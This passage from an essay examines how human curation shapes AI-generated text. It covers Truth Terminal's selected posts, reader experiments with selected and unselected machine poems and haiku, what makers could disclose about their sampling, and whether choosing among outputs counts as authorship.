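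Before the token existed, when people questioned how independent the account was, Ayrey acknowledged prompting the model and curating its announcements, according to Know Your Meme's *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000*. He later told Agnew that he selects branches, generates completions from the parts that stand out and works his way towards "branches of novelty", which is very close to what a Loom user does. He didn't tell Agnew how many branches he rejects for each post, and someone who saw a single post in their feed might not know that he rejects any.

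Choosing for novelty can make an account seem obsessed with a theme that its model rarely produces. Suppose 2 percent of a model's continuations mention a strange theme, and the curator reads 20 before each post and always picks one that mentions the theme if there is one. The theme will appear in 33 percent of the posts. A follower would reasonably conclude that the model produces little else. In Truth Terminal's case, some of the consistency may well come from the model, because Ayrey trained it on a particular body of text. But the posts can't show how much, and both the training text and the choices came from him.

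Ayrey doubts that "agent" clearly describes any one part of this. He told Agnew that it could mean the model, which he felt had persuaded him to act on its behalf, the ideas that people spread, or the bot whose branches he selects. The investors and traders who reacted to the posts were responding to all three together.

Another approach is to stop the maker from choosing the posts. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes giving an AI system sole control of an account and having it post every 30 minutes. Readers then see 48 posts a day that nobody picked, which is a much better sample of what the system writes. But Nous Research points out that a developer may still control the system's memory, the surrounding program and the model itself, and calls the usual arrangement a "puppet show". A developer who can edit the memory can decide what the posts are about without rejecting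 any.

### Readers' judgments of selected and unselected poems

A few experiments have compared selected and unselected output directly, nearly all with poems, which are short enough for a person to read many and choose one. *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (Köbis and Mossink, 2020) reports two such experiments, using GPT-2 and 830 participants in total. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the human poems came from participants in a paid writing task in one experiment and from professional poets in the other. The researchers gave GPT-2 the opening lines of human poems, then paired either its best poem or a random one with a human poem. Participants earned money for telling which was which.

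Köbis and Mossink found that participants couldn't reliably identify the machine's poem when a person had picked the best one, but could when it was chosen at random. In both cases, participants slightly preferred the human poems, whether or not they knew that a machine had written the others.

We would expect this result if selection works, but it is easy to overstate. Suppose readers are right 57 percent of the time about random poems and 53 percent about selected ones, with a margin of error of 5 points on each. Only the 57 percent figure is clearly better than guessing, but the 4-point difference could easily be chance. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of how readers respond to Czech poetry by people and machines, describes the differences Köbis and Mossink found in quality ratings and detection as small.

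Hitsuwari, Ueda and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage in *Does human–AI collaboration lead to more creative art?*. They had 385 people rate haiku by human poets, haiku generated without human involvement, and generated haiku selected by a person. Participants couldn't tell the human haiku from the generated ones, and they rated the selected ones the most beautiful. In Kyoto University's *Basho in the machine* (2022), the researchers present this as a sign that people and AI can make more creative work together.

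The selected haiku were rated higher even than those by professional poets, but according to a Japanese-language announcement from Kyoto University, the person who selected them and most of the raters were novices. This is a reason for caution, because a novice will tend to pick what other novices like, whereas a professional may have written for readers who value something else. The researchers acknowledge that experts might judge haiku quite differently. It would help to repeat the study with a novice and an expert each selecting from the same set of haiku, and with both novices and experts rating the results.

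By 2026, at least one group of readers could no longer tell a model's unselected poems from those of established poets. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) describes a workshop in which people developed a "digital poet" called Naomi Efron. The model then generated 30 poems from a plain prompt, and 50 students and graduates each read six poems, three by the model and three by established poets, drawn at random.

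| Poems by | Judgments | Labelled human | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established poets | 150 | 54% | 46–62% |
| The model | 150 | 52% | 44–60% |

Nobody picked the best poems here, but people had already shaped the model that wrote them. The sample is also small. By a rough calculation that treats every judgment as independent, readers could be anywhere from 9 percentage points less likely to 13 points more likely to label a human poem as human.

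The experiments differ too much in model, language and method to show a trend, but selection should matter less in this kind of test as models improve. If 20 percent of a model's poems would pass as human, a perfect judge picking from ten has an 89 percent chance of finding one that passes. If 90 percent would pass, selection can raise the pass rate by at most 10 percentage points. Selection could still improve the poems in ways a test of authorship doesn't measure.

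These tests also show readers only a few poems, and some faults are visible only across many. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* cites 2024 work that found machine poetry in English less diverse than human poetry in several respects, including meaning. A reader can't see this lack of diversity in one poem, whether or not it was selected, so someone who publishes a single good poem a week can hide it for a long time.

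### What to publish with a curated text

A reader can judge a curated text much better with some information about how the person made it.

| Information | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|
| The opening, and any hidden text given to the model | Which ideas and phrases a person supplied |
| The model, its version, the temperature and the truncation setting | Whether they could try the same thing themselves |
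| The number of continuations at each branch point, and who or what chose | How hard the person had to look |
| Every word a person typed, changed or cut | Which words are the model's |
| The discarded branches | What the model usually writes from the same text |

*Are Language Models Deprived of Electric Sleep?*, an essay written with text-davinci-002, comes closer to this than most. Its author gives the temperature (0.77), top-p (0.9), maximum length and repetition penalties, and prints human writing in bold and the model's in plain text. The author built the essay in five or six steps, each time tidying the text so far and adding a new key sentence for the model to continue.

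The author also discloses a "best of" setting of 18, which means the program generates 18 continuations at each step and returns only the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Over five or six steps, the program generated 90 to 108 passages and returned five or six. The author never saw the rest. Without this disclosure, a reader would assume that the author had taken the model's first answer.

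In the introduction to "Language Ex Machina", Janus names the model, quotes the opening and warns that the text is curated, with occasional small edits. The introduction doesn't mark the edits or give the number of continuations, so readers can't work out how much sampling and choosing the text took.

Readers can easily misread the number of continuations unless the writer also explains how they decided when to stop sampling. If a writer keeps the first acceptable continuation each time and samples 400 to get 20, about 5 percent were acceptable. If the writer always generates four and keeps the best, they keep a quarter of them however good the model is. Abandoned branches also affect the count. In the invented session about Margaret, the writer accepted four of 16 continuations but later abandoned one, so the finished passage used only three.

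Publishing every discarded branch is rarely practical, and nobody will read most of Janus's 10,000-page tree. A random sample would give readers most of the same information. If a writer posts 20 discarded continuations picked at random by a program, and none is coherent, a reader can be fairly confident that fewer than about 14 percent of all the discards are coherent. A reader would learn more about the model from even ten unselected continuations of the opening than from another page of polished text.

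Writers have some reason not to describe the machine's part at length. Doing so is unlikely to help with readers who have what Kyoto University's announcement calls "algorithmic aversion", a tendency to think less of something because a machine made it. There can also be an incentive to play down the human part. Bailey points to *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with a machine-learning program and sold in 2018 for $432,500 as the work of an AI. The machine was the attraction there, as in the Guardian's headline, and drawing attention to the people involved would have spoiled it.

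### Authorship by selection

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in a 2024 essay that art results from making many choices. He admitted he was oversimplifying, but estimated that a 10,000-word story takes about 10,000 choices (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's website). By his count, someone who types a 100-word prompt has made about 100, and the model has to fill in for the rest.

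That describes a person who writes a prompt and accepts the result. Someone who steers a base model makes more choices, and the number depends mainly on how far apart the branch points are. The figures below are for a 10,000-word story with four continuations at each branch point.

| Length of each passage | Choices | Most information the choices can add | Per 100 words of story |
|---|---|---|---|
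| The whole story | 1 | 2 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 300 words | 33 | 67 bits | 0.7 bits |
| 40 words | 250 | 500 bits | 5 bits |
| 10 words | 1,000 | 2,000 bits | 20 bits |
| 1 word | 10,000 | 20,000 bits | 200 bits |

At Gwern's rate of half a bit per character, 100 typed words contain about 250 bits, so a writer who chooses passages 40 words at a time adds at most a fiftieth as much information as one who types the text. A writer who chose every word would match Chiang's 10,000 choices, but this would have little advantage over typing the story.

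Critics of the methods at the top of this table worry about what Max Kreminski calls "the dearth of the author." A tool lets a person produce a lot of text while making few creative decisions, so each page holds little of what the person intended. The last column is a crude measure of this. Branch-by-branch selection scores far better than a single prompt and far worse than ordinary writing, and a writer can raise or lower the score by changing the length of each step.

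It is a crude measure because some choices matter much more than others. The writer's choice to keep the letter from Margaret's dead husband decided what the story was about, but typing "on" after "She put the kettle" is hardly a choice at all. The measure also counts only the passages the writer kept and leaves out the ones they rejected. A writer who reads 20 continuations at each of 250 branch points makes about 5,000 judgments. Most of these are rejections, which give the story much of its taste. Finally, someone who picked at random at every branch point would score as well as a careful reader.

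A person can also choose a line for a meaning that nobody intended when it was generated. Smith used AI Dungeon to write a short story about a lonely man and the robot that manages his working day. She retried often, moved lines around and deleted whole sections. The program generated a line in which the man says "Goodnight, my love" to the robot, and Smith saw that this made the scene a sad picture of modern loneliness. She knew that the program had intended nothing and that she was reading the meaning into the line. She kept the line for that meaning, but she gets almost no credit for it under Chiang's count because she didn't write the words.

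In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, Gwern argues that once viewers have guessed the prompt behind a picture, they lose interest because they learn nothing more from the remaining detail. He suggests testing this by showing people images from successive stages of the same process, to see whether their satisfaction rises with the information the maker has added. The same test would be easy to run with stories. Readers could blindly rate an unselected continuation, a best-of-four version and a heavily steered one, all from the same opening. If they couldn't tell the difference, the steering would matter to the writer's sense of authorship but hardly at all to anyone else.

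The model and the curator may share credit with others. The programmer and poet Allison Parrish told Smith that attributing the Guardian's article to AI is "sort of like attributing the pyramids to the Pharaoh" when workers built them. The workers in her comparison include the people who built the program and those who stitched its output together. Bailey adds the people whose writing the model learned to imitate. But those writers didn't choose to contribute to a particular story, so it is hard to call them its authors.

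Bailey also quotes Casey Reas, who created Processing, a programming tool for artists, as saying that artists should claim responsibility for a work instead of ceding it to their tools. It makes more sense to call a curator responsible for a text than to credit them with it, because they may add very little information to a page, but nothing gets onto it without their approval. Janus wrote almost none of "Language Ex Machina" but, by their own account, let everything into it on purpose, including the fabricated quotations.
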